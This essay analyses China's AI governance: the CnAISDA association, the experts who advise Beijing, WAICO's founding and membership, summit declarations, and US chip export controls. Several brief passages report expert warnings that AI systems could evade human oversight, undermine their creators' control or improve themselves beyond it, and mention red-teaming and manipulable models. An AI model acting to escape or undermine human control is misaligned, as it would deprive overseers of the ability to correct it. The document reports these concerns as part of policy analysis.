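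CnAISDA can convene experts, advise officials and speak to foreign institutes. It does not test models itself, although several members do, and it cannot require a company to do anything. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a separate budget. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

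This outward focus has good reasons behind it besides public relations. Foreign institutes needed a Chinese counterpart, while at home the CAC already decided which models could launch. Singer and colleagues also infer that an association let leaders avoid choosing among rival institutions and placing new burdens on AI companies. A national institute with its own powers would have had to take some of those powers from an existing ministry.

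In Paris, CnAISDA circulated a proposal that went beyond its powers. CnAISDA asked governments and scientists to agree on red lines and set early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also wanted ways to curb the spread of dangerous models.

Its main publicised activity since then has been a session on safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. There, CAICT's head warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The session also produced a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in 2024. Five more companies joined, and all of them promised to take part in international dialogues. However, the revised pledge on frontier risks no longer mentioned agents or robots. Companies can easily promise to attend more meetings, so the new version is weak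 evidence of greater caution. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), Elmgren, Singer and Guest still saw obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence.

### Zheng Nanning's route to the Politburo

Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured to the Politburo at its April 2025 session on AI. According to ChinaTalk, Party staff choose the expert for such lectures and shape the text with him, sometimes over months and through as many as three rehearsals. They want a speaker who will say what Xi expects to hear. An expert may therefore have his best chance to influence the leadership during the preparation, when staff read his drafts and decide what to keep.

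The Party published a summary of Xi's closing remarks but not the lecture. ChinaTalk wrote that Xi's call for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response resembled CnAISDA's Paris proposal. But the State Council had already asked for an early-warning mechanism in 2017, so the shared phrase is weak evidence that the proposal influenced Xi.

ChinaTalk also found a phrase that Xi's drafters may have borrowed from Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua. Xue had led a report that called AI safety a "global public good", and Xi now called AI an "international public good". Xue meant that every country gains when someone reduces AI's dangers, while Xi was talking about spreading AI's benefits to developing countries.

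Three months after the lecture, Zheng spoke at the opening forum of the World AI Conference and devoted one slide to safety. He said AI was beginning to improve itself and, once it controlled its own training, could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that countries and companies rushing to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would weaken human oversight. Concordia AI, whose staff attended the conference, noted that he had not previously spoken in public about frontier risks.

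TC260 used nearly the same words about self-improving AI in its framework of September 2026. In a speech to scientists that July, Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described this as an escalation in his language.

We would expect this sequence if Zheng's warning had reached senior leaders, but he may equally have felt free to raise the subject because Xi had just spoken of "unprecedented" risks. Nobody outside the room knows whether Zheng mentioned self-improving AI in April.

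### The advisers and their foreign contacts

Xue Lan probably has the best access to the leadership of any of CnAISDA's experts. He advises the State Council, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. That lecture makes him a plausible source of Xi's interest in emergency response to AI, though there is no direct evidence of a link.

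Andrew Yao's influence comes more from scientific prestige. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. He is also unusually blunt. In Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that, if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

Zeng Yi has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction and signed a 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments, according to MIRI. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to evaluate Chinese models. In a China Daily interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argued that the usual way of teaching human values to AI, by having people rate its answers, would probably fail for systems far more intelligent than people.

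Fu Ying brings diplomatic experience, and her views on safety are more compatible with Chinese commercial interests. In an article about CnAISDA's launch, she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, who had warned that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models might be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. China's leading developers were publishing their models at the time.

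These experts meet foreigners mostly through unofficial dialogues. Diplomats call a meeting of private experts "Track 2" and one that officials join informally "Track 1.5". Neither kind can bind a government, but participants can test ideas that their governments are not ready to propose.

The best-known series of meetings on AI risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Tsinghua's Zhang Yaqin started in 2023. After meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, the group met in Shanghai in July 2025. In a statement they signed there, Yao, Xue and Fu said that some existing AI systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and called for red lines that others could verify. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the scientists warned that people with limited technical skills might have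 some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

Other dialogues are closer to government. In October 2025, participants in a US–China dialogue on the digital economy discussed more official contact and agreed on recommendations to both governments, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies met American participants at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda. The Asia Society took part in the meeting, so its analysts have a stake in such contacts as well as knowledge of them.

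Unofficial meetings sometimes discuss ideas that later become official policy. In July 2025 Concordia AI, two Tsinghua institutes and several Western organisations held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fourteen months later the US and Chinese governments agreed on their incident channel. But Bessent proposed the alert system, so if the idea came from experts, it may have reached Beijing through Washington.

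### Do the experts move policy?

One view is that these experts have changed what China's leaders think about AI and are slowly changing the rules. Another is that the government mainly uses them to reassure foreigners. Both can be partly true, because scientists can be sincere and still serve the government's image, without knowing how much else they achieve. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts' concern is genuine, but that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to have a part in global discussions.

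Academics helped shape China's main AI regulations, as Sheehan's 2023 research for the Carnegie Endowment showed. There is less evidence that experts have shaped policy on frontier risks. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that much of the academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy, while the CAC worked through TC260.

TC260 wrote its warnings mainly for domestic readers, which suggests that China's talk of AI safety is not meant only for foreigners. The warnings are weaker evidence that the advisers Yao or Zeng had influence, because TC260's staff could have read the industry reports behind the warnings on their own.

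Giving the experts a more visible role would not settle the question either. The Asia Society will treat Zeng's inclusion in a Chinese delegation as a sign of how Beijing approaches the talks. But a government that wanted to look responsible would also send a respected scientist who has warned of extinction.

Better evidence of the experts' influence would come from a case where following their advice meant sacrificing other goals. The Shanghai signatories want developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. If the CAC made that a condition of launch over the industry ministry's objections, and drafts or official explanations traced the rule to the experts' proposals, the experts would clearly have influenced policy. If several Chinese models failed the experts' own tests but still launched on schedule, while the experts kept speaking for China at conferences, it would be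 hard to see their role as more than diplomatic.

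## Rules, institutions and the Global South: diplomacy as a source of influence

China could gain from AI diplomacy even if no AI system ever became dangerous. A government that helps write international rules can shape them to suit its own laws and its companies' products, and hosting an international organisation raises its standing even if the organisation achieves little. Beijing has sought this influence mainly among developing countries, which Chinese diplomats call the Global South. They far outnumber the rich democracies, and each has one vote in the UN General Assembly.

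### How training courses could turn into rules

The influence is supposed to build in steps. China wins partners by offering training and cheap technology. The partners back Chinese texts at the UN and join organisations that China founds. Those organisations then promote rules and technical standards that suit Chinese positions, and the standards make Chinese products easier to adopt.

Brazil and Zambia have both taken some of these steps. Brazil's science ministry and Serpro, a state-owned computing company, signed a protocol with iFlytek, a member of China's 2017 "national team", to develop AI for government use (Digital Watch's *Serpro joins Brazil-China AI cooperation protocol*). Brazil and Zambia were both founding members of WAICO, and Zambia co-chairs a UN group on AI capacity building with China. Neither case proves that China gained political support by providing technology. Brazil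 and China already belonged to BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies, and Brazil could have wanted both the protocol and WAICO membership without a bargain linking them.

Analysts differ on which step matters most. In the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) expects Beijing to use WAICO to agree positions among friendly governments before taking them into UN negotiations. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks norms may spread through infrastructure and models instead of documents. If she is right, Beijing has more to gain from a health ministry building its services on a free Chinese model than from a UN vote.

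Chinese officials have a reason to get involved in AI rules early, because they were late to help set those for the internet. From the 1990s, American diplomats promoted an open network that companies and civil society would help govern. Basu writes that Beijing had to accept those norms abroad while at home it built the Great Firewall to block foreign websites. By 2017, Chinese planners were proposing international AI organisations. CLAWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, calls WAICO China's most serious attempt so far to write technology rules instead of following those of other countries.

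### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for Belt and Road countries on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Britain's summit at Bletchley. This let China speak first, and to a friendlier audience than it would find in Britain.

Much of the initiative would have been familiar to British and American officials, including the passages Huang quotes on keeping AI under human control, testing systems according to their risk, and stopping terrorists from misusing them. But Beijing also made national sovereignty a separate principle, whereas a speech three months earlier had called only for rules that suit each country's conditions. It claimed equal rights to develop and use AI for all countries "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", wording that covers one-party states. It also opposed using AI to manipulate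 public opinion or intervene in other countries' affairs. Democracies could support that as a promise against foreign propaganda, but authoritarian governments could also cite it against foreign criticism.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, which Xi later mentioned with some pride. The consensus is weaker evidence of Chinese influence than it sounds, because the United States also supported the resolution, just as China had supported an American one on safe AI that March. No country had to choose between China and the United States, and General Assembly resolutions are not binding. China gained from the wording. Basu notes that the resolution connects AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty, so Chinese diplomats can now cite an agreed UN text on those themes. They can continue this work in the Group of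 Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a UN group that China and Zambia chair. It has eighty members, counting both countries and UN entities, and holds seminars and other events.

A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published a longer programme and Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO. Xinhua's full translation of the programme, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has 13 points. Most of them concern growth, data, energy, digital infrastructure and help for developing countries. Only the tenth is mainly about safety. In it, Beijing proposed an AI risk-testing system, emergency response mechanisms and the sharing of information about threats. These ideas are sensible and quite similar to the incident channel that Beijing and Washington agreed on 14 months later.

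The action plan does not mention people losing control of AI, although TC260 had described that danger ten months earlier in guidance written primarily for Chinese readers. If officials used such warnings mainly to look responsible abroad, we would expect more alarm in the diplomatic text than in the domestic one. Beijing seems to have decided that developing countries cared more about getting AI than about stopping it.

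Two of the plan's proposals on standards could bring commercial benefits. Beijing wanted a "unified computing power standard system" and suggested "mutual recognition platforms for security assessment", through which countries would accept the results of each other's tests. Mutual recognition could let a Chinese company sell a model abroad based on a test it had passed in China, where the tests put political content first. For most other standards, the plan relies on existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, where China has to persuade other members.

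### What 29 countries founded in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Before that day, no country had formally announced that it would join (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

The agreement sets up an independent organisation of governments. The organisation's aim is for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council of members that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit observers, and any state may join the organisation. Members commit to respecting national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity".

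WAICO has three priorities:

- capacity building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, including by extending the ideas of AI Plus abroad
- support for the UN's work on digital development and AI governance

The second of these would probably help Chinese companies most, as they have more to supply than companies from any other member. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds that WAICO will harmonise technical standards and help AI systems from different countries work together. None of these functions involves inspecting a laboratory, testing a dangerous model or limiting what a developer may train.

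Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, which Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. SESEC's list, which counts Russia as Asian, gives this membership:

| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
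| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

According to SESEC, a Chinese science exchange centre estimates that these 37 countries contain nearly half of the world's people and territory. At least a third of those people live in China. Signatories are most concentrated in China's neighbourhood, where seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have signed.

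The United States, Japan and every member of the European Union stayed out. India also stayed out, although the four other founding members of BRICS joined. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) noted this with some concern for India's position in the bloc. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference, but his country did not sign. Delegations from 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most did not sign.

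Several of the absentees belong to Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists 24 Pax Silica members, including India, Singapore, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan is the only country on both lists.

Most WAICO members use AI but do not build it. Starr checked the founders against the Global AI Index, a ranking by the British company Tortoise Media. China ranked second, and the next-highest founders were Malaysia at 24th, Brazil at 25th and Russia at 29th. China is therefore the only member with frontier developers, and the members could agree on strict rules without affecting any American laboratory. This makes WAICO poorly suited to preventing loss of control, unless China used it to bind its own companies, but reasonably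 suited to gathering votes and customers.

WAICO has done little in public since its founding. The eight extra signatures appear to be its latest formal step, and SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. In August Blablová described it as mostly a container for work China was already doing with individual countries. One example is the China–ASEAN AI Center, which the industry ministry helped to establish. The center's priorities include using large language models in factories and linking Chinese and ASEAN AI industries, according to SESEC's *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing*.

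WAICO's relationship to the UN is awkward. China's 2025 plan called the UN the "main channel" for helping developing countries with digital technology, yet a year later Beijing founded an organisation outside it. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented WAICO as a complement to existing efforts, which it called "partial and often exclusionary". Guterres attended the signing and seemed content with the arrangement. But he also promoted his own projects, including a UN fund for AI development, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He called for countries to recognise each other's standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, which would give safety a larger place than it has in WAICO's priorities.

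### Human control and development in Xi's speech

Xi opened the conference the day after the signing. The full text of his keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), contains four "observations" on what governments should do. The first covers openness and economic development and the second covers risk, in about a hundred English words each. The last two cover culture and global governance.

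The passage on risk is substantive. Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and returned to risk near the end with his line about loss of control. In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. In January, he had raised it only for future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only briefly.

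It is less certain what Xi meant by control. He distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, and Arcesati thinks the first term may refer to flaws in the design of models. But an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal gave human control a wider meaning that included preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati is not convinced that China's leaders worry about the same failures as foreign safety researchers. Xi ended the passage on risk by opposing governments that overstretch the concept of national security, a complaint about American technology restrictions.

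The English text does not use the word "sovereignty", but Xi made a similar point about culture, saying that AI should not erode "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries". A government could cite that principle to request a chatbot that works in its languages, or to demand one that leaves out its critics' views. Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would apply the principle evenly. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is developing with local government data and the languages of its ethnic minorities.

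Xi's pledges, all for the next five years, were these:

- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminars
- centres for applying AI, set up with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, ASEAN, the Arab League and the main regional blocs of Africa and Latin America
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather

The training pledge comes to only a thousand places a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Malaysia alone produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year and needs 50,000 engineers, according to *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026). Courses of this kind could still help Beijing if it chooses the right students, because a few dozen officials can write a country's AI rules. *Sino-ASEAN ties seen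 as key to forging inclusive AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a programme in Kuala Lumpur in January 2026 for just over 100 officials, academics and other representatives.

None of the pledges concerned safety. Xi did not offer to share the results of Chinese tests, report dangerous incidents to other members or restrain any Chinese developer. He also listed China's contributions to AI governance since 2023: the UN resolution, an action plan on capacity building, an initiative to extend AI Plus abroad, and WAICO. He left out the Bletchley Declaration, which deals with the danger he had just warned about. The audience partly explains these omissions, since leaders from developing countries would care more about training places than about a British declaration.

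The same audience makes Xi's warning about loss of control slightly more credible. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for access to advanced models and computing power, and Thailand's, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted help against online scams. Neither request gave Xi a reason to talk about AI escaping human control. But Lu suggests another motive. As Chinese models approach the frontier, foreign customers and governments will expect China's leaders to show that they share international concerns, and a sentence in a speech does that without requiring China to give anything up.

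### What China signed at other countries' summits

Since 2023 Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a civilian AI summit. China took part in all four and signed the texts of three, which suggests that it is not interested only in its own institutions.

| Summit | Main text open to China | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
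| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing AI's benefits widely | Signed | Signed |

Bletchley fits the influence motive least well, because Britain controlled the agenda. But China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, used his speech to repeat the claim from Xi's initiative that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Attending the first summit also earned China recognition as one of the countries that mattered, which Beijing might have wanted whatever it thought of the risks.

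Of the four statements, the one China declined to sign in Seoul was the most specific about loss of control. Ministers named a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of severe risk, and they agreed to work on thresholds for judging when a risk becomes too great. Beijing gave no full public explanation for declining. It may have objected to that content, or to the process, because the host and its allies had agreed a separate leaders' declaration without China the day before. A Chinese company, Zhipu, did sign the voluntary safety commitments for developers announced at the same summit.

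The Paris and New Delhi texts required less of China, so Beijing could look cooperative at both summits without giving anything up. They dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits, which are China's own themes. Signing in Paris had the added advantage that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Basu recounts that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that winning the AI race was the American priority. A year later in New Delhi, the US delegation promoted American dominance of the "AI stack", the chips, models and software that AI services need.

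All four texts were voluntary, so China's three signatures are weak evidence of any motive. Which texts it signed is more useful evidence. It signed two that matched its development agenda, and one of the two that focused on dangerous models.

### Does Beijing export state control of information?

Human rights groups and several Western analysts see WAICO as a way to spread censorship. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, says that institutions shape accepted practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks as well as by passing rules. WAICO could do this without replacing any existing body. Its members could grow used to Chinese practices in Shanghai and then defend them elsewhere. Caster notes that Beijing favours UN processes in which only governments decide over forums such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies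 and activists also have a voice. In his view, what Beijing calls respect for sovereignty amounts to deference to state control of information.

Chinese models provide another route to influence. Basu warns that a language model from a Chinese company might censor content about a right to protest wherever someone uses it. This is a real risk for a ministry that buys a finished service, and a smaller one for skilled developers, who can download an open-weight model and retrain it. But many of WAICO's members have few such developers, which is one reason they want capacity building. News organisations may be affected too. Lingua Sinica reports that China and ASEAN have launched a joint initiative on AI in the media that includes mutual recognition of standards, although details are scarce.

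Both sides of this argument can cite the history of the internet. At first, few governments copied Beijing's system of blocking websites. Today Iran and Russia censor heavily, and democracies such as India and Indonesia shut down networks or block content. Basu attributes this mostly to domestic politics, not to copying China. If that is right, governments adopted something close to the Chinese approach with little need for Chinese institutions. India uses some of these controls but has stayed out of WAICO.

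The main reply to the critics is that developing countries have their own reasons for working with China, and the founding members have stated theirs fairly openly. Indonesia's deputy communications minister spoke of "equitable technology transfer", Starr reports, and its economics minister said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. Russia hopes to sell its own language models. Kazakhstan's president offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia. Malaysia has declared a policy of neutrality, which a former trade minister said included buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei.

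US policy has given governments in the Global South further reasons to consider Chinese AI. Wong and colleagues write that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to US nationals. It later lifted the order, but foreign users had learned that they could lose access suddenly. Chinese models are cheaper, and users who have downloaded the open-weight ones do not face that risk. These advantages can appeal even to governments that don't admire Chinese censorship.

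This reply explains why countries join but does not answer the criticism. A country that joins to get computing power can still end up adopting Chinese standards because its officials trained on them and its suppliers use them. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape* points out that Indonesia became a founding member before its planned AI regulations had taken effect. Its officials could use WAICO to learn from several countries' mistakes, or they could import Chinese rules because those are the ones available. SESEC does not settle whether WAICO's open membership will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

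### How much influence China has gained

In May 2026 Basu found that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions, though they used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars. Part of that finding was out of date by the end of July, when 37 countries had signed WAICO's agreement. He argued more broadly that these countries do not want to adopt China's vision wholesale, and that they also see value in human rights safeguards. Their signatures do not contradict this, because joining WAICO commits them to very little.

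China has therefore made good progress in winning partners and members, but there is still little evidence that WAICO has changed how members vote or write their rules. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic bloc that China helped to found, has agreed to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" for AI, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Xi used almost the same words in July. China probably helped to draft the bloc's statement, so the similarity is better evidence that China shaped the wording than that other members share its views.

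China's record in other fields suggests caution about how much influence its AI diplomacy will bring. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space, which they revised in 2014. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* notes that few countries took it up, and that even governments in favour of binding rules did not support it. Schaefer told DigiChina that Chinese attempts to found technology organisations had not been particularly successful either. She considered this offer more attractive than most, but wanted to see a broader range of countries sign. The eight countries that signed later included Vietnam and Georgia, but no major AI power.

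Money could be another weak point. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that free models help Chinese AI spread but leave its makers little power to charge for it. If the companies can't earn enough, Beijing will have to pay for its influence itself or persuade them to stop giving away their best models.

The pursuit of influence explains China's work with developing countries better than fear of AI does. Beijing set up WAICO with no means of restraining dangerous models, recruited countries that do not build them, and promised training and weather forecasts. Influence is a much weaker explanation for China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration and Xi's remarks on loss of control, which brought little obvious benefit among those countries. The two motives can also support each other. Blablová points to studies in which some leading Chinese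 models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. As these models spread, she writes, WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing of them.

The United States may affect WAICO's growth as much as China does. In January Jacob Helberg, the official who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for its members. But by September his department had drafted a letter warning partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", Wong and colleagues write, citing Reuters. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar quoted by NTU (2026), says both powers are now much more willing to publicly press Southeast Asian governments. If Washington forced a choice, Kazakhstan is the only current member WAICO would stand to lose. The greater loss would be the chance to recruit countries such as Singapore, India and the United Arab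 Emirates, which have much of the technical capacity that WAICO's other members lack.

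## Technology controls: does China use safety talks to win access to chips?

The United States limits China's access to advanced chips but wants its help in preventing AI disasters. Some American analysts therefore suspect that Beijing joins safety talks to trade promises for chips, or to delay new restrictions until its own chip industry catches up.

### What the US controls restrict

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training large language models and of equipment for making advanced chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Meinhardt and Nong describe the two events as a double shock for Chinese developers, who had to match a new technology just as the US government cut off the best hardware for developing it.

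The US Commerce Department has widened the controls since then, with some reversals. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits. It let sales resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That September the department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, the trade scholar Cui writes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. By July 2026 the department had licensed a growing group of Chinese companies to buy the more powerful H200, Levi Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

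In November 2026 the department turned to indirect access. Its new rule took effect on the 19th, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main restrictions:

- **Rented chips.** Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is. On Nvidia's published specifications, the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
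- **Third countries.** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the department considers likely routes for diversion to China. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt.
- **Foreign factories.** Manufacturers outside China have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is not a restricted one. This makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made abroad.

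The rule also scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license chip exports worldwide. In late 2026, Washington was willing to let approved Chinese buyers purchase some older chips while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent better ones.

### What a shortage of computing power does

Developers need large numbers of chips to train a model, and more to run it for as long as people use it. A company with too few has to choose between serving today's customers and training its next model, a conflict Webster sees among Chinese start-ups. Users may wait or go elsewhere if the company puts its chips into training, but its next model will arrive later or be less capable if it uses them to serve customers.

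The chip shortage is also one reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights. American chip controls, which were meant to slow Chinese AI, may therefore have made dangerous models harder to contain.

### The argument that Beijing will trade safety for chips

The argument has three premises: chips are China's main constraint, Washington wants safety commitments, and Beijing will therefore offer one to get the other.

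There is good evidence that chips are a severe constraint on China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms have. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he adds that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called export controls their biggest obstacle. He nevertheless puts China only eight months behind in AI, explaining that Chinese developers also buy, rent and smuggle American chips, and make others with American tools. If he is right, a rule against renting could hurt them badly even as Huawei's output grows.

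It is less clear what Washington would give up in return for safety commitments. American officials do want some cooperation, since Bessent proposed the incident alert system. But Trump has resisted curbs on AI at home, and Congress would probably attack any relaxation of the controls. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That statement would give a Chinese negotiator little reason to think that a promise about model testing would get China those chips.

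The main evidence that Beijing wants to trade safety talks for access to chips comes from the 2024 talks in Geneva. McGuire says the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer (2026) gives much the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* and says the Chinese delegates wanted the controls lifted. Both writers are American, and McGuire worked for the US government, but the complaints fit what Chinese officials say in public.

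Chinese complaints about the controls don't show that China offered anything in return for their removal. Singer writes that "chips for safety" was rejected in 2024, which implies that somebody had raised the idea, but neither he nor McGuire names a safety measure that China offered. China may have tried to bargain and failed early, or its diplomats may just have used a rare meeting on AI to raise their largest grievance on the subject.

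### Why two American analysts reject "chips for safety"

In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease its controls on advanced chips and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the United States should refuse any such deal, and considers a broader bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable.

Singer favours limiting talks to the most extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He thinks such talks have a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese institutions now take these risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. Singer would have the two countries compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave, without sharing the prompts that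 extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge used in some tests.

This proposal assumes instead that Beijing fears AI-assisted terrorism for its own reasons. If so, Washington need not offer concessions to get it to discuss prevention. Concessions could even be counterproductive, since Chinese officials would learn to hold back on safety until they got something in return.

Trading chips for a promise about testing would also favour China, because Beijing could abandon the promise at any time and Chinese companies could keep using the chips. The added computing power would reduce the leverage Washington needed to hold China to its word, a risk that Patell and Guest raised.

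McGuire is more pessimistic than Singer. He doubts that Beijing would bargain in good faith even over narrow limits. Writing before the May 2026 summit, he argued that China's leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists using a dangerous model, so they would avoid any agreement that slowed their efforts to catch up. He also thinks Washington could not verify such an agreement if China signed one.

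He bases this partly on China's record in arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have partly blamed the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions to Washington. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow agreed within nine months on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban.

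McGuire recommends keeping export controls off the agenda and tightening them as far as possible. He thinks this could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that, facing a lead that long, Beijing would want limits on American AI for its own protection and would be afraid of getting caught cheating.

But pressure also makes relief more valuable, so a China two years behind would have even more reason to bring up chips at every meeting, whatever the agenda. It might also respond as it did to earlier sanctions, by spending more on domestic chips and waiting. McGuire's prediction has held up so far in one respect, since Beijing has agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents but has not accepted any limit on what its developers may build.

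### Does Beijing still want American chips?

In 2026 Beijing refused most of the American chips that Washington was prepared to sell, which suggests it was not desperate for them. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "minimal exports" of H200s had reached China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Washington had approved many more sales, and Beijing's import block accounted for much of the gap.

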